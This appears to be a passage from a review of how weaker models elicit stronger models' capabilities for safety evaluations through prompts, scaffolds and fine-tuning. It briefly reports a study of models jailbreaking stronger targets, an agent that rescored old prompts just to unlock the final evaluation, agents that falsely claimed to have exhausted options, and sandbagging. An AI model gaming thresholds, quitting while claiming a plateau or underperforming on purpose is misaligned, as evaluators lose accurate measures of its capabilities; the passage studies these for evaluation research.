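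The improvement rate is very close to the outcome it predicts, since a model that improves its proposals more often will finish higher. Zhang, Chen and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment in which some of the proposals came from a model with similar first-try ability but a lower improvement rate. Results got worse as that model supplied more of the proposals, steeply in route planning and a packing problem but less consistently in prompt writing. An evaluator choosing an eliciting model would do better to measure how well it revises prompts than to rely on its general benchmark scores.

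Most work on the subject still uses a strong model to write the prompts. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on eight target models, using chess puzzles that a program can score. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the eliciting model for every method that needed one. It solved 55% of the puzzles, while the best target solved 32%. The study cost about $800, so rerunning it with a weaker eliciting model and a stronger target would be an affordable test of the harder case.

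Weaker models prompting stronger ones have been tested on a large scale, but only for overcoming refusals. A 2025 study of more than 600 pairs of models found that success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the model writing the prompts. Overcoming a refusal differs from bringing out a skill because a target that refuses may already be able to do the task, and the prompt has to get past training that works against it. A more capable target may also be better at recognizing the prompt's purpose. In an ordinary capability test the target cooperates, and a capable one can often make up for a vague or clumsy instruction. The fall in success might therefore exaggerate how much a weaker prompt writer loses in such tests.

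### Stopping too early

In OPRO and GEPA, a program controls how many attempts the eliciting model makes. When an agent runs the search and decides when to submit, it can also fall short by giving up too early. An experiment from June 2026 measured how much this can hurt the results. Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a prompt that would make the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 write poems that a judge would like. The judge was also Opus 4.6, working from preferences that the agent couldn't see, and the researchers used five such judges. The agent could have batches of poems scored during the search, up to a limit that the researchers varied from 100 to 10,000 scores.

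Without help, the agent used more scores when it had a larger budget, but a smaller share of the budget. The researchers then tried generic advice and changes to the agent's scaffold. They advised the agent to keep looking for different hypotheses, compare high- and low-scoring poems, and run controlled comparisons. They also told it that the task was learnable, that some prompt would score about 9 on the judge's scale, and that a score of 4 was far from the best. The advice and regular fresh starts together roughly doubled the final score at every budget.

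The statement about learnability accounted for much of the improvement, though it contained nothing about poetry or the judge's preferences. With GPT-5.5 as the eliciting model and a budget of 1,000, adding it alone raised performance from 0.133 to 0.412 on the researchers' normalised scale. With Opus 4.6, the full advice helped the agent get more out of each score but did not lead it to use more of them. At the largest budget, the agent spent about 1.3 times as many tokens on the work and used fewer scores.

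Making the agent continue worked badly. In one condition, the scaffold saved each submission and told the agent to work harder. In 13 of the 15 runs at the largest budget, the agent later wrote that it had reached a plateau or exhausted its options, and it stopped asking for scores. On average, it left more than half the budget unused. In another condition, the agent learned that the final evaluation would open only once it had used 95% of the budget. It then rescored old prompts in very large batches until it reached 95%.

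Replacing the agent with a fresh copy each time it submitted worked much better. The new copy received the saved prompt, a summary from its predecessor and all the earlier results. Regularly compressing the agent's working text had a similar effect. These methods helped even with small budgets that the agent would have spent anyway. At a budget of 1,000, the agent used about 2.4 times as many tokens as with the advice alone, which suggests that it was analysing each result more. A long instruction urging the agent to try hard did not help, and neither did a manager agent that divided the budget among other agents.

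An eliciting model can therefore leave a capability hidden because it wrongly concludes that nothing better exists or does too little work, even if it has the skill to go further. This widens the gap, described earlier, between the best procedure the model could find and the best one it proposes. It also makes the planned budget a poor measure of effort. A log that ends with "no further improvement is possible" and half the budget unused is weak evidence about the target's capabilities.

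The remedy is harder to apply when testing for a dangerous capability. The researchers could tell the agent that a near-perfect prompt existed, but an evaluator testing a new model is trying to find out whether one does. Telling the agent so anyway might make it usefully persistent, or it might only lead it to write prompts that exploit mistakes in the scoring. In the experiment, a judge model scored the poems, and a strong model elicited a weaker one. The results show that these failures can happen even when the eliciting model is much more capable, but not whether weaker models give up sooner.

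### Training a model to write prompts

Evaluators can also train a small model specifically to write prompts. In *WST*, Ge, Li and Huang (2025) trained models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to write instructions for target models of 7 to 8 billion. For each question, the small model wrote an instruction and the target answered several times. The small model's reward was the target's average score with the instruction minus its average score without it. Reinforcement learning (training that makes rewarded outputs more likely) then adjusted the small model's weights.

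After training, the small models improved larger targets' performance in maths and in giving helpful and harmless answers, which they had not done before training. Much larger models without the training sometimes wrote instructions that made the target perform slightly worse. So practice on the target made up for a lack of general ability, at least on these tasks. The maths result is less clear because the small model there was a maths specialist, and some of the targets were general-purpose models that may have been worse at maths despite their size. Since the small model wrote a new instruction for every question, it could have been passing on parts of the solution.

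Investigator agents take the idea further. They are models trained to work backwards from an output to a prompt that would produce it. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, write the basic problem as finding the prompt *x* that maximises *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability that the target responds to *x* with a chosen text *y*. Searching from scratch for every *y* would be very slow, so they train the investigator in three stages:

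1. They run the target on a large collection of ordinary prompts and save its responses. They then train the investigator on the pairs in reverse, so that it learns to predict the prompt from the response.
2. The investigator proposes several prompts for each desired output. A program checks which of them makes that output more probable, and further training shifts the investigator towards the better ones.
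3. They repeat the second stage with a penalty for strategies that the investigator has already found, so that it has to discover others.

The third stage adds a penalty because the investigator otherwise settles on one strategy. To get the words "over the lazy dog", it can ask the target to repeat them or give it "The quick brown fox jumps" to complete. Without the penalty, in some runs the investigator learned mostly to ask for repetition.

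Training can make up for an investigator's weaker general ability because the investigator learns from the target's own outputs. Running a prompt and seeing the output is easy, even when working out the right prompt by reasoning would be very hard. After many thousands of examples, the investigator can learn which prompts work on this particular target without being able to explain why or do the target's work itself. Most of the search's computation happens during training, and the investigator can then handle new outputs quickly. But this version needs the target's output probabilities, which an outside evaluator may not have, and a new target could require new training.

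Measuring a capability also requires a different goal from producing a chosen text. If the investigator is given the correct answer to a chemistry problem, it can put the answer in the prompt, and the target's response then shows only that the target can copy. A second version of the method replaces the exact text with criteria for the response, but a judge model decides whether the response meets them, and judge models make errors. Ge and colleagues' arrangement suits capability testing better, because their small model received only the question and, on the maths problems, was rewarded when the target answered correctly.

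## Scaffolds built by models

An eliciting model that writes a scaffold can change far more than one that writes only a prompt. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, mentions two systems that show how much changing the scaffold can improve performance. The designers of SWE-agent substantially improved a fixed model's coding just by changing the interface between the model and its computer. Meta-Harness, an automated search over harnesses, found some that outperformed hand-designed ones on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work.

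The same freedom lets the eliciting model, or builder, write code that does the target's work. A high score may then reflect the builder's ability more than the target's, which makes these experiments harder to interpret than the ones on prompts.

### One target, eight builders

The most direct comparison of builders comes from *AI4AI at Test-Time*. Eight models, one of them at four levels of reasoning effort, wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4 mini. The tests were four sets of theory-of-mind questions, which ask what people believe or want:

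- BigToM (1,200 questions) asks what a character believes, wants or will do, which often depends on whether they saw something change.
- Hi-ToM (1,200) nests beliefs up to four deep, as in what Anna thinks Ben thinks.
- MMToM-QA (600) asks for a person's likely goal or belief, given what they did around the house.
- MuMA-ToM (900) asks about several people's goals and their beliefs about one another's goals.

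The builder worked as a coding agent in a folder that held instructions, sample code for calling the target, and 195 questions with answers, about 5% of the total. It could test a scaffold on these questions, read the failures and revise. It then submitted a script, which a person ran once on the full test. The researchers ran each combination of builder, target and coding platform three times, giving 57 runs with GPT-5.4 mini as the target and 15 with the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash.

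The table gives the target's average percentage score on the four tests. The human-designed scaffold is UserHarness, which some of the same researchers had built for theory-of-mind questions.

| Builder | Target: GPT-5.4 mini | Target: Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain prompt) | 48.8 | 76.1 |
| Grok-0.1 | 56.3 | 78.0 |
| Codex-5.3 | 67.5 | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 68.1 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7, low effort | 71.1 | – |
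| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 88.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.0 | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.3 | 87.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, highest effort | 85.6 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 | 90.1 |
| Human-designed scaffold | 93.9 | 94.1 |

All 57 scaffolds for GPT-5.4 mini beat its unaided score, but that score is suspiciously low. The model got 41% on MMToM-QA, where each question has two possible answers and guessing would get about 50%. Over 600 questions, a model falls that far below chance only if the scoring program often can't parse its answers or the model systematically misreads the questions. Every scaffold forced the answers into a fixed format, and 45 of them added rules for questions that depend on a negation or on "most" versus "least" likely. Those 45 scored 9 points higher on average than the other 12. Part of the gain therefore probably came from fixing what METR calls spurious failures.

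The builders differed more in how much they improved their scaffolds than in how well their first attempts scored. First attempts averaged 55% on the tuning questions for GPT-5.4 mini, 52% for Sonnet 4.6 and 64% for GPT-5.5. Their best attempts reached 71% for GPT-5.4 mini, 86% for Sonnet and 92% for GPT-5.5. All three tested their scaffolds about five to seven times. The number of tests barely predicted the final score (*r* = 0.17), but feedback could still have helped. Scores rose by 22 points on average between a builder's first attempt and its best, and some builders improved much more per test than others.

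Extra reasoning had a similar effect. As Opus 4.7's reasoning effort went from low to medium, high and extra-high, GPT-5.4 mini's final score rose from 71.1% to 79.3%, 80.7% and 85.6%. On the tuning questions, the lowest and highest settings started 6 points apart and finished 20 apart. Opus 4.7 has the same weights at every setting, so the low-effort builder's ceiling came from its reasoning budget. More computation raised that ceiling by more than 14 points, nearly half the difference between the best and worst builders in the table. An evaluator who limits the eliciting model's reasoning could therefore lose about as much performance as one who picks a weaker model.

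Luck also affected the results. Sonnet 4.6 produced scaffolds that scored 66.9%, 82.9% and 87.0% in three runs with the same platform and instructions. On MuMA-ToM, the worst of these scored 50% and the best 95%. An evaluator who had only the worst scaffold would have reported that GPT-5.4 mini gets half of the MuMA-ToM questions right.

The best score on the tuning questions predicted the final score almost perfectly (*r* = 0.96), so an evaluator can build several scaffolds and keep the one that does best in tuning. At least one of the top scaffolds corrected each of 97% of the target's original errors, but this figure overstates how useful the scaffolds are. Most of the questions have only two or three possible answers, so scaffolds that disagree will include the correct answer to many of them by chance, and an evaluator would still need to know which scaffold's answer to use.

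### A stronger target

Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 76.1% unaided, so scaffolds had less room to improve its score. Its score varied by 14 points depending on which of five builders made the scaffold, compared with 29 points for GPT-5.4 mini with the same builders and platform.

The builder still mattered about as much in relative terms. The weakest builder recovered 17% of the gap between the unaided score and the human-designed scaffold's score for GPT-5.4 mini and 11% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while the best recovered 81% and 90%. The stronger target lost fewer points with a poor builder mainly because it already answered most questions correctly without help. On a hard test of a dangerous capability, even a strong target may fail most tasks unaided, and it could then lose many more points with a poor builder.

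Scaffolds also lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's score in 9 of the 20 combinations of builder and test, but never lowered GPT-5.4 mini's. Most of the loss was on tests where Gemini already did well. Its average fell from 82% to 77% on Hi-ToM and from 98% to 96% on MuMA-ToM. One scaffold built by Grok-0.1 lowered Gemini's overall score to 68.5%. An evaluator can avoid much of this loss by keeping the plain prompt as a candidate and using it wherever no scaffold beats it during tuning.

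Almost all of Gemini's average gain came from BigToM. Unaided, it scored 49% on that test, about chance for questions with two possible answers, but 98% on MuMA-ToM, which looks harder. This suggests that the plain prompt was a poor fit for BigToM, or that the answer key follows a convention that builders could learn from the labelled questions. Either would make the gain a poor measure of how well builders bring out reasoning.

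Gemini 3.5 Flash got its best single result, 93.9%, with a scaffold it had built for itself, which performed almost as well as the human-designed one. Its two other attempts reached 84.3% and 83.4%. A model can therefore build a very good scaffold for itself, but not reliably.

These results don't directly test whether a weaker model can build a scaffold that brings out a stronger model's abilities, which is the case that matters most to evaluators of frontier models. Grok-0.1 may be weaker than Gemini 3.5 Flash, but the researchers did not report its unaided score. They also did not ask GPT-5.4 mini, whose unaided score was 27 points below Gemini's, to build a scaffold for Gemini, which would have been a direct test.

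### Drawing ability out or putting it in

Elicitation draws out ability that the target already has. A scaffold adds ability when the builder's code or knowledge does the work that the evaluator wants to measure. The scaffolds in *AI4AI at Test-Time* both elicited ability and added it.

In 18 of the runs with GPT-5.4 mini, records show which answers came from fixed code without a call to the target. Code supplied 78% to 99% of the answers in the five scaffolds that GPT-5.5 built, and all of the answers in the Opus 4.7 scaffold mentioned earlier. Across the 18 runs, scaffolds that relied more on code tended to score higher (*r* = 0.72). The researchers encouraged this reliance on code by asking builders to reduce the target's "cognitive load". The tests also varied in how easily a builder could turn them into rules. On average, code answered 94% of the BigToM questions but only 36% of those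 in MuMA-ToM.

The high scores from GPT-5.5's scaffolds therefore mostly reflect GPT-5.5's ability. Its scaffolds beat GPT-5.4 mini's own by 19 points, but that gap doesn't measure how much a weaker eliciting model underestimates the target, because some of the points come from GPT-5.5 rather than the target.

Some builders also drew ability out of the target model, GPT-5.4 mini. In Sonnet 4.6's best run, code answered 46% of the questions and the overall score was 87%. Even if the code made no mistakes, GPT-5.4 mini must have got about 76% of the remaining questions right. With the plain prompt, it had scored about 50% over all the questions, and about the same with BigToM left out. Unless the questions left to it were unusually easy, the scaffold made it considerably better at answering them. The scaffolds GPT-5.4 mini built for itself often didn't bring this improvement. On MuMA-ToM, the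 hardest test to turn into code, they averaged 47.4%, compared with 46.9% for the plain prompt.

An evaluator could separate the scaffold's contribution to the score from the target model's by rerunning the scaffold with a much weaker model in the target's place. If the score hardly falls, most of it comes from the scaffold. A scaffold that answers everything in code would fail this check, because its score would be the same with any model.

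Another approach is to choose tasks that the builder cannot finish in advance. In *Learning Meta-Skills for Agent Harness Design in Test-Time AI4AI* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol built harnesses for Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B. These target models were tested on Harness-Bench, a set of varied office-style and coding workflows, and NewtonBench, where the target has to discover a scientific law by running experiments. The target always ran the task and submitted the answer itself, although a harness could give it tools that did part of the analysis.

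Under these conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong builder, achieved much less. Its harnesses raised the three targets' average score from 51.4% in the basic environment to 56.4%. In one of the six combinations of target and test, Qwen3.8 Flash on NewtonBench, they lowered the score by nearly 4 points. GPT-5.4 mini, by contrast, averaged a 27-point gain with scaffolds on theory-of-mind questions. The comparison isn't exact, because GPT-5.6 Sol had to write a new harness for each test task without first seeing the target attempt it.

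Qian and colleagues then let the builder learn from experience. It built harnesses for 11 development tasks from Harness-Bench and 32 from NewtonBench, and read records of what the target did with them. After each task, it could add or revise one general principle in a written list. Each principle states when the target needs support, what the harness should provide, and which judgements the target must still make. For example, if a target may edit a file after checking it, the harness should track versions and make the target check again. With the finished list, the same builder raised the average by another 9 points, to 65.3%, without any change to either model's weights.

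Giving the list to the targets as advice raised the average to only 53.3%. The targets needed someone to turn the principles into working tools and checks. This is a problem for evaluators who hope a weak eliciting model can just pass good advice to a strong target, although a stronger target might make better use of the advice.

The principles also took time to improve scores. For two targets on NewtonBench, the first pass through the development tasks changed the score by about a point or less, and the second raised it by 12 to 13 points. An evaluator who stopped after one pass would have concluded that experience didn't help. But one of the two targets got worse on Harness-Bench late in the process, so more learning wasn't always better.

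### A small builder that beat GPT-4o

In the experiments by Nie and colleagues, discussed earlier, a builder with only 7 billion parameters outdid GPT-4o. The theory-of-mind results would suggest the opposite, and much of the explanation lies in how the researchers trained it. Their training data came from a loop:

1. The builder writes five candidate workflows, and a program runs each of them with the target on questions with known answers.
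2. A workflow earns a reward of 1 if it beats every earlier one, 0.5 if it beats only the previous one, and 0 otherwise.
3. The best of the five becomes the starting point for the next round, but the others stay in the training data as well.
4. Training makes the builder more likely to write workflows like the successful ones. A workflow with a reward of 1 counts about twelve times as much as one with a reward of 0.

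The loop produced 212 training sequences. Training took one hour on a high-end graphics processor, and collecting the data cost $10 to $20 per test in calls to the target. The builder then wrote one workflow in each of ten rounds.

The loop depends on labelled questions. Nie and colleagues had 128 of them for most tests, so the builder never had to judge for itself whether an answer was right.

The next table compares builders on five of the seven tests, with GPT-4o mini as the target. GPT-4o was the builder in both ADAS and AFlow, another earlier framework for designing workflows. The last three rows use the new framework with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B as the builder. MATH tests maths, MBPP tests programming and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

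| Builder and framework | GSM Hard | MATH | MBPP | MMLU Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ADAS | 52.5 | 51.4 | 74.0 | 58.4 | 39.6 |
| GPT-4o, AFlow | 52.0 | 58.4 | 83.9 | 59.2 | 42.0 |
| 7B, untrained | 60.6 | 58.6 | 86.0 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
| 7B, imitation training | 57.2 | 61.9 | 72.4 | 63.0 | 39.6 |
| 7B, reward training | 76.6 | 63.0 | 86.8 | 64.8 | 45.9 |

The 24-point lead on GSM Hard is an outlier. On the other six tests, the trained builder beat the better of the two GPT-4o methods by 3 to 6 points. Some of these leads amount to only a few questions. The GPQA test set has 138 questions, so a lead of 3.9 points is about five questions.

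The lead on GSM Hard has at least two sources. The untrained 7B model already scored 8 points higher than GPT-4o did with ADAS. Unless the small model was a better builder from the start, the new framework must account for at least those 8 points. It lets the builder write the workflow freely, provides ready-made functions for calling the target and running code, and allows up to three attempts to repair a workflow that crashes. Training on rewards, which favoured the workflows that had worked, added the other 16 points. It helped more, and more reliably, than training the model to imitate the same data, which raised the scores on MATH and MMLU Pro by 2 to 3 points but lowered the score on GSM Hard by about 3 points and on MBPP by nearly 14.

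Nie and colleagues also ran GPT-4o in the new framework on two sets of grade-school maths problems, which is the comparison that best isolates the effect of training. The trained 7B model did better on both sets, so on this kind of task an hour of training helped more than GPT-4o's greater general ability.

GSM Hard scores are also hard to interpret because the target writes Python programs to do the arithmetic on the test's large numbers. When Nie and colleagues gave workflows designed for GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, those models scored 77.6% and 78.2%, barely more than GPT-4o mini's 76.6%. Mistakes in the answer key may keep every model near that level. Alternatively, the Python interpreter may have removed what would be the main difference between the models, how well they handle large numbers. Because the workflow elicits the ability to write short programs, the score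 is a fair measure of what the target can do with tools, but not of its arithmetic.

The targets are a further limitation. The researchers designed workflows for GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which, unlike current models, do not reason at length before answering. Telling such a model to write code, check its work or vote over five attempts can help a great deal. A current model may do much of this unprompted, so a small builder would need less obvious ideas to improve it. The 7B builder was also a coding specialist and newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it may have been at least as good at writing Python.

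### Practice with newer targets

*FlowSteer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took the idea further with a small builder and several more recent targets. The builder assembles a separate workflow for each question, one change at a time, from a library of 12 kinds of step, such as planning, programming, checking and voting. After each change, a program reports whether the change worked and, if not, why it failed and how to fix it. The target then runs the finished workflow and produces the answer. In training, the builder earns a reward for a well-formed workflow and a further reward if that workflow also produces a correct answer.

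The researchers trained three versions of the builder, each with a different target, and then tried them on targets they had not trained with. The table gives average scores over twelve tests of maths, question answering and programming.

| The builder practised with | GPT-4o mini | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No builder | 58.3 | 66.4 | 72.9 | 78.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 72.4 | 80.6 | 82.6 | 87.2 |
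| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.1 | 80.0 | 85.8 | 89.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.5 | 80.1 | 83.6 | 92.0 |

Every version improved every target. Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest of the four, gained almost 9 points from a small builder that had practised only with the much weaker GPT-OSS-120B. This is good evidence against a hard ceiling at the builder's own level, at least on ordinary tests with known answers. The targets stayed in the same order, with wide gaps between them, so scores still depended heavily on the target's own ability.

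The builder helped less when it had practised with a different target model. Opus 4.5 gained 13.6 points from the version that had practised with it, and about a third less from the version that had practised with GPT-OSS-120B. The loss was only about half a point when GPT-OSS-120B was the target and 2 to 3 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. Three targets are too few to establish a trend, but the pattern is worrying for evaluators, who would often have to use a builder that had practised on older and weaker models. If the schedule allowed, a developer could let the builder practise with the new model before testing that model.

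People also supplied some of the skill by writing the library of steps. As Zhang and colleagues enlarged the library from 4 kinds of step to 14, the average score rose from 63.6% to 74.6%. A weak model with a good library may never have to invent a step, but it is then limited to what the library allows. If a cyberattack or a laboratory procedure needed a kind of step that nobody had included, the model could not acquire it through practice alone.

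*MetaAgent-X* (2026) describes a system that trains the builder and the target together, which makes gains harder to attribute. On the AIME 2025 maths competition, half of the improvement from training came from the target solving problems within the same structure as before, and half came from the builder switching to a better structure. The competition has 30 problems, so each half is at most a few problems. The gain within the same structure isn't evidence about scaffolds, because training changed the target's weights.

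### Skill, training and feedback

FlowSteer's ablations, which remove one part of a system at a time, help separate the effects of training and feedback. With GPT-4o mini as the target, the builder added 6 points to the average score without reinforcement learning and 16 points with it. On the programming test MBPP, GPT-4o mini scored 64.8% unaided, 64.1% with the untrained builder and 84.4% with the trained one. Without the environment that runs each change and reports on it, the score was 63.3%. The gain on MBPP needed both training and feedback, so it can't be divided into a fixed share for each.

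On the MATH test, the two were less dependent on each other. GPT-4o mini scored 60.9% unaided and 81.3% with the full system, and still scored 73.4% when the feedback environment was removed. Each test had only 128 questions, so differences of a few points between versions could be due to chance.

The effect of relative skill is harder to isolate. The theory-of-mind experiments held the target and the labelled questions fixed, and the best builder averaged 31 points more than the worst. That is the largest effect of builder choice in any of these experiments, but it is partly because some builders wrote code that replaced the target, and changing a single model's reasoning effort produced nearly half as much variation. In the experiments where the target did more of the task itself, practice mattered more than the builder's initial ability. GPT-5.6 Sol gained nearly twice as much from experience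 with its targets as from its unaided skill as a builder, and training accounted for most of the gain in FlowSteer and most of the 7B model's lead on GSM Hard.

A weaker model can build good workflows if it has been trained with a similar target model and can check the workflows against known answers. An untrained weak model is much less likely to help. It may leave the score unchanged, as on MBPP, or lower it, as Grok-0.1 sometimes did with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

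All of these builders learned from tasks that had either known answers or a program to score the results. An evaluator of a dangerous capability may have few such tasks, and none of the researchers tested how the builders perform without them. GPT-5.4 mini fell furthest behind the stronger builders at learning from failures, even though it had the correct answers.

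## Fine-tuning data and training runs produced by models

Because fine-tuning changes the target model's weights, it can bring out abilities that a prompt misses. An eliciting model can write the answers that the target trains on, or it can do the engineer's whole job of finding the data, writing the training code, running it and deciding when to stop. Researchers have studied weak models writing answers for strong targets, but people ran the training. In the experiments where agents do the whole job, mostly strong agents have trained small targets. An evaluator who had a weaker agent fine-tune a frontier model would face both difficulties at once, because the agent would be weaker than its target and would also have to run the training.

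### Training on a weaker model's answers

Weak-to-strong training means fine-tuning a stronger model on labels or answers from a weaker one. OpenAI researchers proposed it as a small version of a future problem, in which people have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a small language model in the human's place and followed the same steps for each task:

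1. They fine-tuned the small model, the supervisor, on correct answers and had it label a fresh set of examples. Some of its labels were wrong.
2. They fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct answers and treated its score as the most the larger model could do, or its full score.

They summarised each result as the performance gap recovered:

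performance gap recovered = (trained student − supervisor) / (full score − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the trained student scores 75% and the full score is 90%, training has closed 15 points of the 30-point gap, so the performance gap recovered is 50%. The other 15 points are the elicitation shortfall.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest was trained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. With a supervisor at roughly the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on 22 language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues added a training term that rewards the student for confident answers, even where they contradict the supervisor's label. Results were much worse when the student had to learn which of ChatGPT's answers people prefer. No single method worked well on everything they tried.

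A student trained on flawed labels can outperform its supervisor instead of copying the flaws. Burns and colleagues attribute this to what the student already knows, since the labels mostly serve to identify the task. Suppose a supervisor sorts film reviews into positive and negative and gets 30% of them wrong at random. The student can't predict the random mistakes, but it can already tell whether a reviewer liked the film, and that matches 70% of the labels. It learns to label reviews that way and reaches an accuracy well above 70%. If the supervisor's mistakes are all on sarcastic reviews, a capable student can learn that pattern too, and will then mislabel sarcastic reviews even though it understands sarcasm. Weak models' mistakes do depend on the example, which makes them harder to overcome than random ones.

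These experiments are good evidence that a model can elicit performance above its own level, but they cover only short answers, such as a label or the solution to a chess puzzle. To elicit a cyberattack in the same way, the weak model would have to write long sequences of commands, and one wrong command can ruin the rest. The students also weren't underperforming on purpose, as a sandbagging model would be.

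### When nobody has the correct answers

Burns and colleagues knew the full score only because they had correct answers for every task. An evaluator with enough correct answers would normally train the target on them and skip the weak supervisor. Weak labels are most useful where nobody can supply correct ones, but there the full score is unknown, so the performance gap recovered can't be calculated. If the supervisor scores 60% and the student 75%, the performance gap recovered is 75% if the full score is 80%, but 37.5% if the full score is 100%.

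Without any correct answers, the evaluator can't measure the student's 75% either. Checking the student against the weak labels would favor a student that copies the supervisor's mistakes. On a task with two possible answers, a perfect student agrees with a 60%-accurate supervisor on 60% of the questions, while a student that has copied every mistake agrees on 100%. A few hundred expert-checked answers would be enough to measure both models, even if they were too few to train on.

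Correct answers also help with smaller decisions, such as when to stop training. Awano and Suzuki (2026) recall in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that Burns and colleagues had to stop early, before the student fitted its supervisor's mistakes too closely. An evaluator needs some correct answers to tell when a student starts getting worse. Burns and colleagues also checked their results against correct answers many times while developing their methods, although they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of those checks. An evaluator with no correct answers will probably recover less of the student's capability than they did.

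They point out another reason their results may be too favourable. The students had read large amounts of human writing, including competent work on tasks like these, so the ability was probably easy to elicit. A model may have learned a superhuman skill in some other way, and such a skill could be harder to elicit.

Some elicitation needs no labels. On the ChatGPT preference task, the best method was to train the student on task-related text before it saw any weak labels. A more ambitious idea is to drop the weak labels entirely and look for a set of answers that are consistent according to the model itself. These answers can still be wrong, because a model can consistently answer as a careless person would or repeat a popular misconception, and nothing in the answers would reveal it. Label-free training therefore still needs a check against known answers before a low score counts as evidence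 that the model lacks the capability.

### Which supervisors help

Weak-to-strong training works much better on some tasks than on others. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked for the reason in how similar the two models' mistakes are. Their measure compares how often the models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

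similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models are each right on 80% of two-choice questions and their mistakes are unrelated, they would agree on 68% of the questions, with both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. If they instead agree on 84%, which is halfway between 68% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The full version of the measure also uses the probabilities that the models give to each answer.

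Goel and colleagues used each of four supervisors (1 to 3 billion parameters) to train each of three students (7 to 9 billion) on 15 of the language tasks from 2023. Students gained less on tasks where they were more similar to their supervisors (*r* = −0.85). Differences in accuracy could explain much of that correlation, because a supervisor that is far more accurate than its student is both less similar to it and has more to teach it. When they controlled for the difference in accuracy, the correlation weakened to −0.35. That is still unlikely to be due to chance, but similarity accounts for only about an eighth of the remaining variation.

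The average scores put the gains in perspective:

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct answers | 86.3% |
| Student combined with everything the supervisor knew | 89.2% |

The supervisors were smaller than the students but started out better at the tasks because they had already trained on correct answers. By the formula, which measures recovery from the supervisor's score, the students recovered 46% of the gap. They made two thirds of the improvement that correct answers would have given them, and the elicitation shortfall was only 3.8 points. An evaluator cares about this shortfall because it measures how far the target ends up below its own best.

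The last row of the table estimates what a student could reach if it also absorbed knowledge that only the supervisor had. To test whether students do this, Goel and colleagues split the test questions by which model got them right. When the supervisor was wrong but the student trained on correct answers was right, the weakly trained student was right 71.9% of the time. It could not have learned those answers from its supervisor, so they are evidence of elicitation. When the reverse was true, the weakly trained student was right 42.2% of the time, which Goel and colleagues attribute to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. Some of that 42.2% is probably luck, because two training runs of one model often disagree on borderline questions, and when there are only two possible answers, one of the runs must be right.

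Fine-tuning on weak labels can therefore add ability as well as elicit it, just as a scaffold can. The added ability belongs in an estimate of what an attacker with the same two models could achieve, but it is little evidence of what the target could do before fine-tuning.

These results suggest choosing a supervisor whose mistakes differ from the target's, but such supervisors may be getting scarcer. Goel and colleagues studied 130 language models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They also caution that they have shown only a correlation, because nobody knows how to make one model less similar to another without changing its abilities.

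### A theory of what weak labels do

Awano and Suzuki offer a mathematical account of how weak labels could elicit something a model already half knows. Their models are simple networks with two layers, far from a modern language model, but the steps are clear:

1. A prompt and its response become a point in a space with many dimensions, *d*. Skill at a task means knowing the one direction in that space along which answers get better.
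2. Earlier training has given the strong model a smaller region, with *s* dimensions, that contains the right direction. It doesn't yet know which direction in the region is the right one.
3. A small model specialised in the task has found the direction approximately.
4. The strong model produces examples, mostly from its own region. The weak model scores them, and the strong model adjusts towards the direction that the scores favour.

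The number of training steps then grows roughly as *s*^(3/2) and doesn't depend on *d*. The strong model's existing knowledge shortens the search, and the weak model only has to indicate the direction. In a simulation with *d* = 1,024 and *s* = 128, the relevant parts of the strong model reached an alignment of about 0.95 (1 is perfect) with the right direction within 10,000 steps.

The proof guarantees that the student's error can be brought down to a floor, which is set by the largest of three quantities: the weak model's error in its scores, its error in the direction, and the share of examples that fall outside the task. Awano and Suzuki take this to mean that the student cannot get below the floor, but the proof does not rule that out. The result is still consistent with a hard ceiling, where a poor supervisor leaves a shortfall that more training won't remove.

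In this theory, the strong model comes out ahead because it learns the target skill while keeping other skills that the weak model never had. The theory doesn't explain how a student can beat its supervisor at the supervisor's own task. Awano and Suzuki also show that ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers can destroy related skills that the strong model already had. In the simulation, the parts of the network responsible for a related task drifted to an alignment of about 0.8 with the new task's direction before the network had finished learning the new task. The two procedures used different examples, so the difference between them can't be attributed to weak versus correct labels alone. A long hacking exercise draws on many skills at once, and the result suggests that training for one of them could lower overall performance, so it is worth testing the target both before and after fine-tuning.

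### Agents that run the whole training process

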